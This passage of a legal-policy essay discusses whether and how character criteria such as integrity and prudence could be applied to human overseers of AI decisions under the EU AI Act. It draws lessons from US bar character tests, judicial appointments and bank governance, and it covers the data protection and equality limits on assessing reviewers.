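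The few refusals followed no consistent standard, and some jurisdictions had no written criteria. One local committee in Michigan declined to certify an applicant who had broken a fishing licence law ten years earlier. Around the same time, other examiners in the state admitted people convicted of child molesting and of conspiring to bomb a public building.

Rhode also thought the test came "both too early and too late". Applicants had not yet faced the pressures of legal practice, but they had already spent years and a great deal of money on training, which made examiners reluctant to turn them away.

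Such a low refusal rate limits how much protection the test can give. Suppose 200 of 10,000 applicants would commit serious misconduct as lawyers. At a refusal rate of 0.2%, the examiners turn away 20 people. Even if all 20 were among those 200, the other 180 would become lawyers. The test could also protect the public by discouraging unsuitable people from applying, but refusal statistics don't measure this effect.

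Levin quotes a 1978 report in which a member of a New York character committee feared that publishing those statistics would "ruin the mystique of the committee".

### Politics, prejudice and the Supreme Court

Bar admission committees used their discretion against people they disliked. According to the ABA Journal's *Lines in the Sand*, they once commonly rejected applicants solely because of a minority or immigrant background or unpopular politics. Rhode lists women, radicals, adulterers and bankrupts among those the character requirement has kept out.

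New Mexico would not let Rudolph Schware take the bar examination. He had grown up poor in New York and joined the Young Communist League in 1932, while still at school. He took an Italian name to get past employers who would not hire Jews. Police arrested him during the 1934 dock strikes and again in 1940 for allegedly recruiting volunteers for the Spanish Civil War, but no case came to trial. He left the Communist Party in 1940, served as a paratrooper and then studied law, after telling the dean about his past.

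In *Schware v. Board of Bar Examiners* (1957), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Schware. It held that a state may require lawyers to have good moral character, but each requirement must be rationally connected to the applicant's fitness or ability to practice law. An arrest without a trial shows little more than that someone was suspicious. The Court also held that the state could not combine his aliases, arrests and party membership into a finding of bad character, because none of the three justified a refusal and there was so much evidence of his good character.

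On the same day, the U.S. Supreme Court decided the first case of Raphael Konigsberg, a social worker and former army captain. He had criticised the Korean War and refused to tell California's examiners whether he had been a Communist. Forty-two people vouched for him, including a priest and a rabbi, and nobody testified against his character. The court found no rational basis for California's refusal to admit him to the bar. It called "good moral character" an "unusually ambiguous" term that anyone could define to suit their own attitudes, which made it a "dangerous instrument" for discrimination. California's lawyer defined the term as honesty, fairness and respect for the law and for other people's rights. But in the cases he cited, the state's courts had looked for proven wrongdoing, such as forgery or fraud.

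California questioned Konigsberg again, he again refused to say whether he had belonged to the Communist Party, and the examiners rejected him for obstructing their investigation. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld this decision in 1961, reasoning that an applicant who bears the burden of proof must answer relevant questions, and that a state may refuse someone if the evidence for and against their character is evenly balanced. The same day, the Court also ruled against George Anastaplo, who taught at the University of Chicago and had also declined to answer.

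Anastaplo and Konigsberg gave up a career rather than abandon a principle under pressure. This was evidence of integrity on Calhoun's account, which requires people to stand by their best judgement in front of others. Yet a character test had excluded them for it, or at least for the way they showed it. In 1971 the US Supreme Court narrowed the states' power to exclude applicants. In *In re Stolar* and *Baird v. State Bar of Arizona*, it overturned the rejection of applicants who would not answer broad questions about the organisations they belonged to.

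Prejudice about applicants' private lives lasted longer. In 1978 the Florida Supreme Court held that a gay applicant could satisfy the requirement of good moral character, but it limited the ruling to sexual orientation and left open how it would treat evidence that an applicant had "actually engaged in homosexual acts".

### Do admission files predict misconduct?

Bar examiners ask about applicants' pasts because they believe the answers help identify future problem lawyers. As of 2023, Levin knew of only two published studies that had tested this belief. One, from Minnesota in 1992, suggested a link between some conduct before admission and later discipline, but its design was not rigorous. Informal tracking in Michigan found no correlation.

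Levin conducted the other study with Christine Zozula and Peter Siegelman. They took lawyers admitted in Connecticut between 1989 and 1992, followed them until 2009, and compared the admission files of 152 who had been disciplined with those of 1,198 who had not. No item in the files made a substantial difference to the likelihood of discipline. Levin reports that overdue credit card accounts raised it by 2.7% and a history of mental health problems by 2.2%, though the mental health history mattered only for milder sanctions. Being male raised it by 2.5%, almost as much as overdue credit card accounts. The researchers also tried and failed to combine the items into a model that predicted who would be disciplined.

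Levin (2014), in *Rethinking the Character and Fitness Inquiry*, calls the size of these effects "extremely low" and thinks it very unlikely that anyone would be refused over such a small risk.

The Connecticut figures cover only admitted applicants, so they cannot show how refused applicants would have behaved, although by one estimate only about 0.14% were refused. Discipline is also an incomplete measure, since regulators never learn of much misconduct. But if past arrests, debts and academic offences were strong signs of a bad lawyer, some trace of this should have appeared over 17 years or more. Integrity questionnaires have a better record than this, though their validity is modest and disputed.

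### Recent cases and reforms

The character test for new lawyers has improved since 1985. More states publish criteria, and committees ask less about cohabitation or marijuana. Almost half of the jurisdictions can now admit someone conditionally, meaning regulators monitor the new lawyer for a time. Florida did this for 14 people in 2020 and eight in 2021. But 11 states still had no published standards when Levin wrote, and the three states that reported refusals turned away a total of two applicants in a year.

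Court decisions show how the remaining discretion can go wrong. Abby Padlock, an applicant to the Wisconsin bar, had once transported marijuana for sale. When a member of the state's Board of Bar Examiners questioned her directly, she admitted to an earlier drug deal for which she had not been prosecuted, and the board counted the admission against her. The Wisconsin Supreme Court reversed the decision in 2021, partly because requiring such disclosures would put honest candidates at a disadvantage. Washington's highest court unanimously admitted Tara Simmons, who had rebuilt her life after prison. It compared her with a man whom Washington's board had accepted on similar facts and found no sufficient difference in their attitudes "except for their gender".

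Debt can also count as a character flaw. *Law Student Debt + Public Interest Career = Character and Fitness Fail* discusses Hassan Jonathan Griffin, whom Ohio kept out of the legal profession in 2011. Griffin owed $170,000 in student loans and $16,500 in consumer debt, and had made no payments on the loans since graduating. If an agency applied the same rule to overseers, it might exclude the people who best understand how being refused a benefit affects someone.

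Levin adds that committees expect applicants to reveal everything and to show "abject deference". They also look for remorse, though research on judges has found that some see remorse in behaviour that others consider remorseless. A panel that interviewed overseers this way could easily favour people who defer to authority, when the job requires someone who will contradict it.

The character test for lawyers deters some people from applying to law school. In a Stanford survey of 47 people with criminal records who were considering law school, more than half listed worries about the character inquiry among their three main reasons for not having applied. The inquiry deters Black and Latino people most, because American police arrest them disproportionately. Many states also ask about mental health, which discourages students from seeking treatment. A similar question on an overseer's application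 could lead an exhausted caseworker to hide their exhaustion, which is one cause of failed oversight.

Law360's *Bar Character Test Seen As Vital Despite Flaws* (2015) reports that many legal professionals consider even an imperfect character test vital to public trust and to the profession's right to regulate itself. Levin accepts that the inquiry tells new lawyers and the public what conduct to expect, but a published code could do that with less burden on applicants. If the public trusts lawyers because it believes the bad ones have been screened out, it is mistaken.

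### Judges

The Bangalore Principles of Judicial Conduct, which senior judges from several countries completed in 2002 and the UN's Economic and Social Council endorsed in 2006, come closest to Levitina's list. Their six values are independence, impartiality, integrity, propriety, equality, and competence and diligence. Integrity requires that a judge's conduct be "above reproach in the view of a reasonable observer". The principles turn each value into duties, such as withdrawing from a case in which the judge has a financial interest, and leave enforcement to each country. But they govern people who are already judges and contain no test for selecting new ones.

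In England and Wales, the Judicial Appointments Commission must select candidates solely on merit, and may not select anyone unless it is satisfied that they are of good character. It assesses the two separately. To assess character, it asks candidates to declare convictions, insolvency and professional complaints, and checks with the police, the tax authority and professional regulators. To assess merit, it uses tests, references, role plays and interviews, which can show good judgement. A rejected candidate can complain to an ombudsman about how the Commission handled the application or seek judicial review, but neither the ombudsman nor the court can replace the Commission's view of the candidate just because they disagree with it.

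A committee of the American Bar Association has rated nominees to the US federal courts on integrity, professional competence and judicial temperament, largely through confidential interviews with lawyers and judges who know them. Maya Sen (2014), in *How Judicial Qualification Ratings May Disadvantage Minority and Female Candidates*, found that women and minority nominees received lower ratings than white men with comparable education, experience and party affiliation. She also found that the ratings did not predict how often higher courts would reverse a judge's decisions. Because the ratings combine all three criteria, the bias may not come from the judgement of integrity. Reversals are also a poor measure of character. Still, the confidentiality makes it hard for nominees to find out which colleague doubted them and why.

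### Hospital ethics consultants

Hospital ethics consultants advise on decisions such as whether to continue life support when a patient's family and doctors disagree. They cannot override anyone, and they often work for the hospital whose staff they may have to contradict. *Core Competencies for Healthcare Ethics Consultation* (2011), published by their US professional body, the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities, lists qualities a good consultant needs, including patience, compassion, honesty, courage, prudence, humility and integrity. These would cover most of what Levitina wants from overseers.

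The society's certification programme, which began in 2018, tests almost none of this. Candidates need a bachelor's degree and 400 hours of experience before taking a multiple-choice examination on topics such as ethical concepts, law and how to run a consultation. A commission sets the standard, and candidates who fail can try again. Certification is voluntary, so the hospital decides whom to employ.

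The society had earlier tried a method that came closer to observing judgement. In a pilot that Eric Kodish, Joseph Fins and colleagues described in 2013, candidates would submit a portfolio of their cases and then answer questions about it in an oral examination. This takes assessors much longer than marking a multiple-choice paper. The society eventually built its certificate around a written examination, and an agency that needed thousands of overseers would face the same pressure to save assessors' time.

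A consultant can therefore pass without anyone asking whether they would stand up to a senior surgeon. This limit is acceptable as long as the hospital does not treat the certificate as proof of courage. The list of traits can still guide training and help colleagues give feedback.

### Seeking virtue or excluding misconduct

Some of these tests are virtue tests, which require a candidate to show a good quality, such as courage or temperament. Exclusion tests reject only people with proven misconduct or an unmanageable conflict of interest.

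| Test | Kind | Who decides | Main evidence | Ways to challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euro area bank managers: reputation | Exclusion | Bank, then supervisor | Convictions, investigations, dismissals | Review board, EU courts |
| Euro area bank managers: independence of mind | Virtue, plus exclusion for conflicts | Bank, then supervisor | Past behaviour, declared interests | Review board, EU courts |
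| UK certified bank staff | Mostly exclusion | Employer, every year | References, records | Written reasons, employment law |
| US lawyers | Virtue in wording, mostly exclusion in practice | Bar examiners | Long questionnaire, records, interviews | State's highest court |
| Judges in England and Wales: good character | Exclusion | Appointments commission | Declarations checked with authorities | Ombudsman, judicial review |
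| US federal judges: bar association rating | Virtue | Committee of lawyers | Confidential interviews | The Senate can disregard it |
| US ethics consultants | Virtues listed, knowledge tested | Certification commission | Experience, written examination | Retaking the examination |

Exclusion tests have the better record on fairness. A person accused of fare dodging or falsifying files knows the allegation and can dispute it, and a court can compare the decision with others. The worst episodes in the history of the lawyers' test came when committees went beyond proven wrongdoing and judged whether an applicant was the right sort of person. Replacing "good moral character" with "integrity, prudence and benevolence" would not make the committee's test more precise, because those three terms are also vague.

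Neither kind of test has been shown to predict conduct well. The Connecticut files recorded past misconduct, which exclusion tests rely on, yet they barely distinguished future offenders from other lawyers. Exclusion therefore needs a justification other than prediction. An agency could hardly ask applicants to trust its reviews if it knowingly let someone who had forged case records review their refusals, even if that person was unlikely to do it again. This reasoning supports barring people for a few serious and relevant acts, but not searching through everyone's past.

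Exclusion tests also miss people who have never been tempted or caught. The senior officials behind Robodebt had risen through the public service and would probably have passed most of the tests in the table. They needed independence of mind, which the bankers' guidelines rightly name. A bank can observe this quality in a few dozen senior people who work with the assessors for years, but judging it in an interview with a stranger would be much harder.

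### A test for junior and numerous overseers

A regulator could not examine thousands of benefits caseworkers the way the ECB examines bank directors. Employers would have to do most of the vetting, as British banks do for their certified staff. One advantage is that Rhode's complaint that screening comes too early and too late applies less to overseers. They have not usually spent years qualifying for this one role, and their employer can watch how they handle real files before confirming the appointment.

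But the employer is also the organisation the overseer is supposed to check. A manager who resents overrides could decide that a caseworker lacks "prudence" or "sound judgement", and a junior employee without savings or a lawyer would struggle to prove otherwise. Colleen Taylor's superiors could have used such a test against her. This is the strongest reason to prefer an exclusion test, which bars overseers only for proven misconduct on a short list. Managers can abuse that test too, but they have to produce evidence.

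The agency should therefore bear the burden of proof, whereas in American bar admissions the applicant bears it. The agency should publish the list, give written reasons, and let the caseworker appeal to someone outside their own chain of management. Removing a serving overseer should require approval from a level above the managers whose decisions that overseer checks, as removing a bank's head of risk does. When there is a conflict of interest, the agency only has to give the file to a colleague.

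The other qualities on Levitina's list can work as duties for people already in the role, as in the Bangalore Principles. For example, a caseworker can follow the duty "Record only the reviews you carried out", and a supervisor can check it. It is harder to judge whether the caseworker has integrity, which bar examiners have been unable to determine about applicants even after 45 questions and a hearing.

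Suppose three people apply to review refusals at the benefits agency. One has a conviction for shoplifting at 19, another owes €12,000 on credit cards, and the third lost a job last year after an independent inquiry proved that they had signed off inspections they never made. Under the rule in *Schware*, the agency would ask how each fact bears on the work. The shoplifting is old and has little to do with reviewing files. The debt might matter if the caseworker handled money, but this one does not. The false inspections are recent, proven and almost identical to the misconduct that would make an overseer useless, so the agency could fairly reject the third applicant and tell them when they may apply again.

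## How character criteria could be joined to the legal requirements

The AI Act requires overseers to have "competence". If that includes character, EU law may already require deployers to reject people on character grounds, such as having signed off inspections they never made. Otherwise, deployers can still write character criteria into their policies, job descriptions and impact assessments, as Levitina proposes. Data protection, equality and employment law limit how they may test people against these criteria.

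### Whether "competence" includes character

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires overseers to have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". In ordinary English, a skilful surgeon who takes bribes is competent but dishonest, which suggests that competence doesn't include character. A person who won't open files unless someone is watching arguably lacks something *necessary* for the job, but that quality need not be part of competence, just as a delivery job may require a driving licence and good manners without manners being part of the licence.

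The EU's own educational frameworks offer better support for a broad reading. Overseers need AI literacy as part of their competence, and a recital to the July 2026 amendments suggests that the Commission and member states could promote that literacy using DigComp, a framework of digital skills for citizens. In DigComp, competence combines knowledge, skills and attitudes. These attitudes include curiosity and a critical view of technology, which might help a caseworker to doubt an output but have little to do with honesty under pressure.

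The purpose of the rule also favours including character. Under Article 14, oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. EU courts often interpret a provision in the light of its purpose, and an overseer who confirms a refusal they know is wrong defeats the purpose of this one. However, deployers that breach Article 26 risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover. A court would probably hesitate to uphold such a fine against a bank for having insufficiently benevolent overseers when the bank could not have known from the text that it had to check for benevolence.

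Elsewhere, the AI Act explicitly requires integrity from notified bodies, the independent organisations that assess certain high-risk systems before companies may sell them. The European Commission's *Article 31*, in the version of 27 July 2026, requires them to show both the highest degree of "professional integrity" and "the requisite competence" in their field. They must also have documented procedures to safeguard impartiality, and avoid activities, such as consultancy, that might conflict with their integrity. Naming both qualities would have been unnecessary if competence included integrity. For overseers, the Act requires only competence, training, authority and support.

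This contrast is weaker than it looks. The phrase about professional integrity comes almost word for word from a template that the EU adopted in 2008 for its product laws, so the drafters may have copied it without considering overseers. It also applies to organisations that earn fees from the companies they assess, which creates a temptation that a salaried caseworker does not face in the same form.

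However, regulators have already read character into a legal requirement about ability. The GDPR requires organisations to choose data protection officers, who monitor compliance from within, for their professional qualities, especially their expert knowledge and their ability to fulfil their tasks. It doesn't mention integrity, but guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2017 list integrity and high professional ethics among the personal qualities that this ability involves. The term "professional qualities" does, though, allow this reading more easily than "competence" would.

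The law also makes both roles independent. A notified body must be independent of the company whose system it assesses, and an employer may not tell a data protection officer how to do the job or dismiss them for doing it. Article 26 gives overseers no such protection. If a court or regulator read integrity into "competence", overseers would face a similar requirement without the safeguards that make it easier to meet.

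The GDPR guidelines leave even less room for character, because the AEPD reads competence there as the legal power to change a decision.

Article 26(2) therefore probably does not oblige deployers to assess character, but it does not stop them either, since Article 26(3) preserves their freedom to organise their own resources. The Commission may clarify the point, because in July 2026 the European Union extended the Commission's duty to write guidelines to cover Article 26. The guidelines could reasonably advise deployers not to appoint someone they know has falsified reviews, because nobody can rely on that person to perform the task. Deriving a duty to recruit prudent or benevolent people from the same word would be much harder.

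### Policies, job descriptions and periodic review

Without a legal definition of competence, deployers tend to document very little. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that teams often point to an organisational chart as proof of properly assigned oversight. A chart can show who a reviewer's manager is, but not whether the reviewer can recognise a wrongful loan refusal.

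The internal policies Levitina proposes would fill this gap by setting out the skills and standards reviewers must meet and how the organisation will assess them. A job description can then turn the standards into duties, such as recording only the reviews that the reviewer has carried out. It should also list the reviewer's powers. The EDPS recommends that the task description state explicitly that an operator may override the system, which would help a reviewer whose manager later objects to an override.

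For periodic review, Levitina wants overseers to be able to explain why they intervened and what they expected to happen. The records should allow someone else to trace and audit the human part of a decision. Reviewers could also ask the data protection officer for a second opinion. That suits a question about the use of personal data, but an officer who helped to decide individual loans would later have to check their own decisions, so the bank would need another senior colleague for those cases.

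### The two impact assessments

A regulator can ask to see an impact assessment, whereas an internal policy may go unused. The GDPR requires an assessment for automated decisions that evaluate people systematically and affect them significantly. The organisation must describe the processing, examine whether it is necessary, assess the risks and list its measures to address them. Levitina argues that the organisation should also set requirements for human reviewers and assess their performance. The GDPR does not expressly require this, but a bank that lists human review as its protection against wrongful refusals should be able to show that the review works.

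The AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment applies to fewer organisations. The European Commission's *Article 27* lists public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of systems for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A bank that uses AI to score consumers' credit must therefore carry one out, but an ordinary company that uses AI to hire staff does not have to.

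The deployer must describe how and how often it will use the system, whom the system may affect, what harm it may cause, how human oversight will work, and what will happen if something goes wrong. The part on oversight follows the provider's instructions. A bank could perhaps complete that part by writing that "trained credit officers review all refusals", without evidence that the officers catch errors. The bank could add character criteria to that part or to the part on internal governance, but neither requires them.

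*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum for public-sector deployers, so national authorities may demand more scrutiny. If that is right, a member state could require its benefits agency to report how it assesses caseworkers, although the argument does not extend to banks.

The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, could have more influence through the questionnaire it must develop for these assessments. Deployers must submit the completed form to the authority that supervises them. If the form included a question about how deployers check their overseers' performance, every bank covered by Article 27 would have to answer it. Under the July 2026 amendments, deployers may refer to relevant parts of their GDPR assessment instead of repeating them, so a bank could describe its standards for overseers once for both documents.

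The GDPR assessment would be a sensible starting point because it is already compulsory. Article 27 of the AI Act, which requires the fundamental rights assessment, applies only from December 2027. Even then, the Act's rules for high-risk systems will cover a system already in use only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030. A bank that leaves its credit model unchanged could therefore avoid the fundamental rights assessment for years.

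### An entry for a bank

Suppose a bank's AI model recommends refusing 5,000 loan applications a year, and reviewers examine each refusal before it takes effect. An audit finds that 500 are wrong, often because the model has missed income from a second job or attached another person's debt to the applicant. There are nine correct refusals for every wrong one, so the reviewers do more good than harm as long as their false override rate stays below a ninth of their hit rate. The bank sets a minimum hit rate of 60% and a maximum false override rate of 4%. Reviewers who just met both targets would leave

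500 × 0.4 + 4,500 × 0.04 = 200 + 180 = 380 errors

instead of 500. At 15 minutes per file, the work takes 1,250 hours a year. The entry in the impact assessment could read as follows.

| Criterion | What the reviewer must do | What the bank must provide | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Know the lending rules, the model's inputs and its common errors; meet both targets | 1,250 hours a year, access to income and debt records, a working override | Work sample before appointment; inserted errors afterwards |
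| Integrity | Record only completed reviews; mark the rest as unreviewed; report pressure to sign without reading | No quota that makes review impossible; a reporting line outside the lending department | Records compared with system logs; interview answer confirmed by a referee; no recent, proven falsification of records |
| Prudence | Use exceptions for the purpose they serve; refer unclear cases; give reasons for overrides | Guidance on recurring disputes; a senior colleague to consult | Scenarios marked on reasoning where experts disagree; written reasons marked without the reviewer's name |
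| Impartiality | Examine every file with equal care; declare personal connections to applicants | Pay that does not depend on loan volumes or losses; a colleague to take over conflicted files | Matched files with results pooled across the team; declarations of interest |

Only the expertise row has numerical targets, because the bank can measure errors much more accurately than honesty or judgement. The integrity row describes what an honest reviewer would do in this post and where the bank would look for signs that a reviewer had not done so, but it doesn't certify that anyone is honest. Equal care for every applicant, in the last row, covers the useful part of benevolence.

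The column on what the bank must provide is just as important. If the lending department cuts the review time to 600 hours and the hit rate falls to 30%, readers of the assessment can see that the bank broke its own commitment first. The version sent to the authority should describe the post and the team's results. Scores for named reviewers should be kept in restricted personnel files.

For banks, complying with financial rules on internal governance counts as fulfilling the AI Act's duty to monitor a system's operation, but Article 26(2) still requires them to appoint competent overseers. The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026, gives consumers a right to human intervention when a lender assesses their creditworthiness automatically. It also requires lenders to act honestly and fairly, which gives banks a reason to expect the same of their reviewers,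 but it does not specify how to test them.

### Limits on assessing staff

The evidence in the table is mostly personal data about the reviewers, who have the same data protection rights as the people applying for loans. The bank must tell the reviewers that it inserts errors into the queue, but need not say which files are tests. It may also need a separate impact assessment, because guidance from the data protection authorities lists systematic monitoring of employees as a case that probably requires one.

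Under Article 10 of the GDPR, an employer may process data about criminal convictions and offences only under the control of official authority or where EU or national law authorises it with appropriate safeguards. A candidate's consent is not enough. Whether the bank may check reviewers' convictions therefore depends on the country and the post. An earlier employer's finding that someone signed reviews they never made is not a conviction, but Article 10 could still apply if the record treats the conduct as a criminal offence.

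Article 9 of the GDPR restricts the use of data about health, ethnic origin, sexual orientation, trade union membership, and political, religious or philosophical beliefs. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that the article also covers data from which someone can infer such facts. A personality questionnaire could reveal an illness by asking about low mood, or political views by asking whether people in debt deserve help. The bank should instead ask how a candidate would handle a particular file.

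An employer may be allowed to ask candidates about their character but still use the answers unlawfully. If an employer automatically rejected candidates based on an integrity score, Article 22 would normally apply, and the candidates could be entitled to human review. Adding a manager who always followed the score would not solve the problem, just as a caseworker who confirms every refusal does not make the refusals human decisions.

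EU equality law prohibits tests that put a protected group at a particular disadvantage unless the employer can show that they are an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. Suppose the bank uses a questionnaire in complicated language that 120 of 150 candidates from the ethnic majority pass (80%), but only 30 of 50 from ethnic minorities (60%). Careful oversight is a legitimate aim, but the bank would struggle to show that the questionnaire was necessary, because integrity tests have modest validity and it could use a work sample with realistic files instead. The bank must also make reasonable adjustments for disabled candidates, such as extra time for someone with dyslexia.

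Using AI to assess reviewers adds legal duties. The European Commission's examples of high-risk systems include a background check that gives job applicants a risk score based on matters such as employment gaps, debts and "controversial online activity". Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that the rules can cover a recruitment system even if a human makes the final decision. Once the high-risk rules apply, a bank that used such a tool to find honest overseers would also have to appoint competent overseers for the tool.

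The same category covers AI that monitors workers' performance or, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 57*, assigns tasks on the basis of personal traits. Software that sent the hardest files to the reviewers it rated most prudent would be an example. But the Commission's examples leave some useful methods outside the strict rules, including a tool that gives employees private feedback on voluntary training and one that looks for bias in anonymised records of past hiring decisions. Practice files and team-wide audits of overrides could follow these examples. A simple program that inserts errors and counts how many each reviewer catches may not be AI.

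The AI Act also prohibits AI that infers emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's example of an exception is monitoring a pilot's tiredness. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the definition of an emotion recognition system, which covers software that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data such as facial images. The bank could not use a video interview tool meant to detect compassion in a candidate's face. Software that analyses only written answers uses no biometric data, but could still be high-risk.

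The prohibition has applied since 2 February 2025. A year later, no authority had announced any action over the Act's prohibited practices, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. That gives the bank little reassurance, because an applicant who failed the interview would have good reason to complain.

Finally, the bank has to involve its staff. Article 26(7) requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them. This duty covers only AI and does not require consultation. A separate EU directive from 2002 requires many larger employers to consult staff representatives on decisions likely to change the organisation of work substantially. National law may go further. In Germany, an employer needs its works council's agreement for staff questionnaires and general assessment criteria. The AI Act permits rules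 that protect workers better than it does. Consultation is also useful because staff representatives may notice how a manager could cite "poor judgement" to remove a reviewer who overrides too many refusals.

### Who takes the blame

Even a lawful standard can cause harm by making the individual reviewer easier to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how people in such positions take the blame for failures of an automated system they had little control over, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

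The law limits how far this can succeed. In a 2024 case, a customer of the legal publisher juris kept receiving advertising after objecting to it, and the company argued that someone had ignored its instructions. The EU's Court of Justice held that a company cannot avoid liability under the GDPR merely by pointing to a failure by someone acting under its authority. Under the AI Act, the duties in Article 26 likewise fall on the deployer, not the overseer. Neither rule prevents the bank from disciplining the reviewer or naming them to the press.

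The 2026 drone experiment offers some evidence on how people in this position see their responsibility. Faas and colleagues recruited participants online, assigned each to one level of restriction, and gave them seven seconds to choose an action when the drone ran into trouble. In the first nine situations, the simulated AI always left the correct action available, so participants with only one selectable action chose more accurately and faster than those with two, four or six. Participants with two options were not significantly more accurate than those with six. Participants rejected every option in fewer than 2% of decisions.

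After the unavoidable crash in the tenth situation, participants rated their own responsibility and that of the AI and its developer. Those with a single option felt less responsible and less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between their actions and the crash. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly between the groups. The abstract reports the same for the AI, but the detailed results include a difference between the groups with one and six options.

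Participants with several options thus felt more responsible for a crash that none of their options could have prevented. A conscientious reviewer might similarly accept blame for a wrongful refusal because an override button was available, even though the screen hid the applicant's second income. Faas and colleagues also found no sign that the developer gets more of the blame when overseers feel less responsible. They did not ask about the deployer, so their results don't show whether standards for individuals shift blame away from it. Unlike a bank reviewer, their participants also had no job to lose.

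An organisation can guard against this by deciding in advance how it will investigate failures. The EDPS checklist calls for a root-cause analysis, with systemic reviews instead of scapegoating. If reviewers miss 40 wrongful refusals in a month, the bank should find out whether they had the right information, enough time and a working override before considering their motives. The checklist also says that a system has a design problem if it needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm, and that the organisation should fix the problem before putting the system into operation. By that standard, a bank whose model gets one refusal in ten wrong should probably repair the model before demanding more of its reviewers.

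Reviewers also need protection when they do their job well, and EU whistleblower law already provides part of what Levitina proposes. It covers reports of data protection breaches and, since August 2026, of infringements of the AI Act. If an employer punishes someone after such a report, it generally has to prove that it had another reason. But a reviewer whom the bank transfers for correcting too many refusals may not be protected, because overriding a decision does not amount to reporting that someone broke the law.

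The Platform Work Directive solves this by protecting people for carrying out oversight, whether or not they report a breach. The bank could likewise promise in its own policy not to dismiss, discipline or reduce the pay of a reviewer for overrides made in good faith. The promise should not cover someone who falsifies records, or who keeps overriding correct refusals after being retrained. The bank would have to prove such a case with logs and verified files, because a high number of overrides might only mean that the model had made many mistakes.
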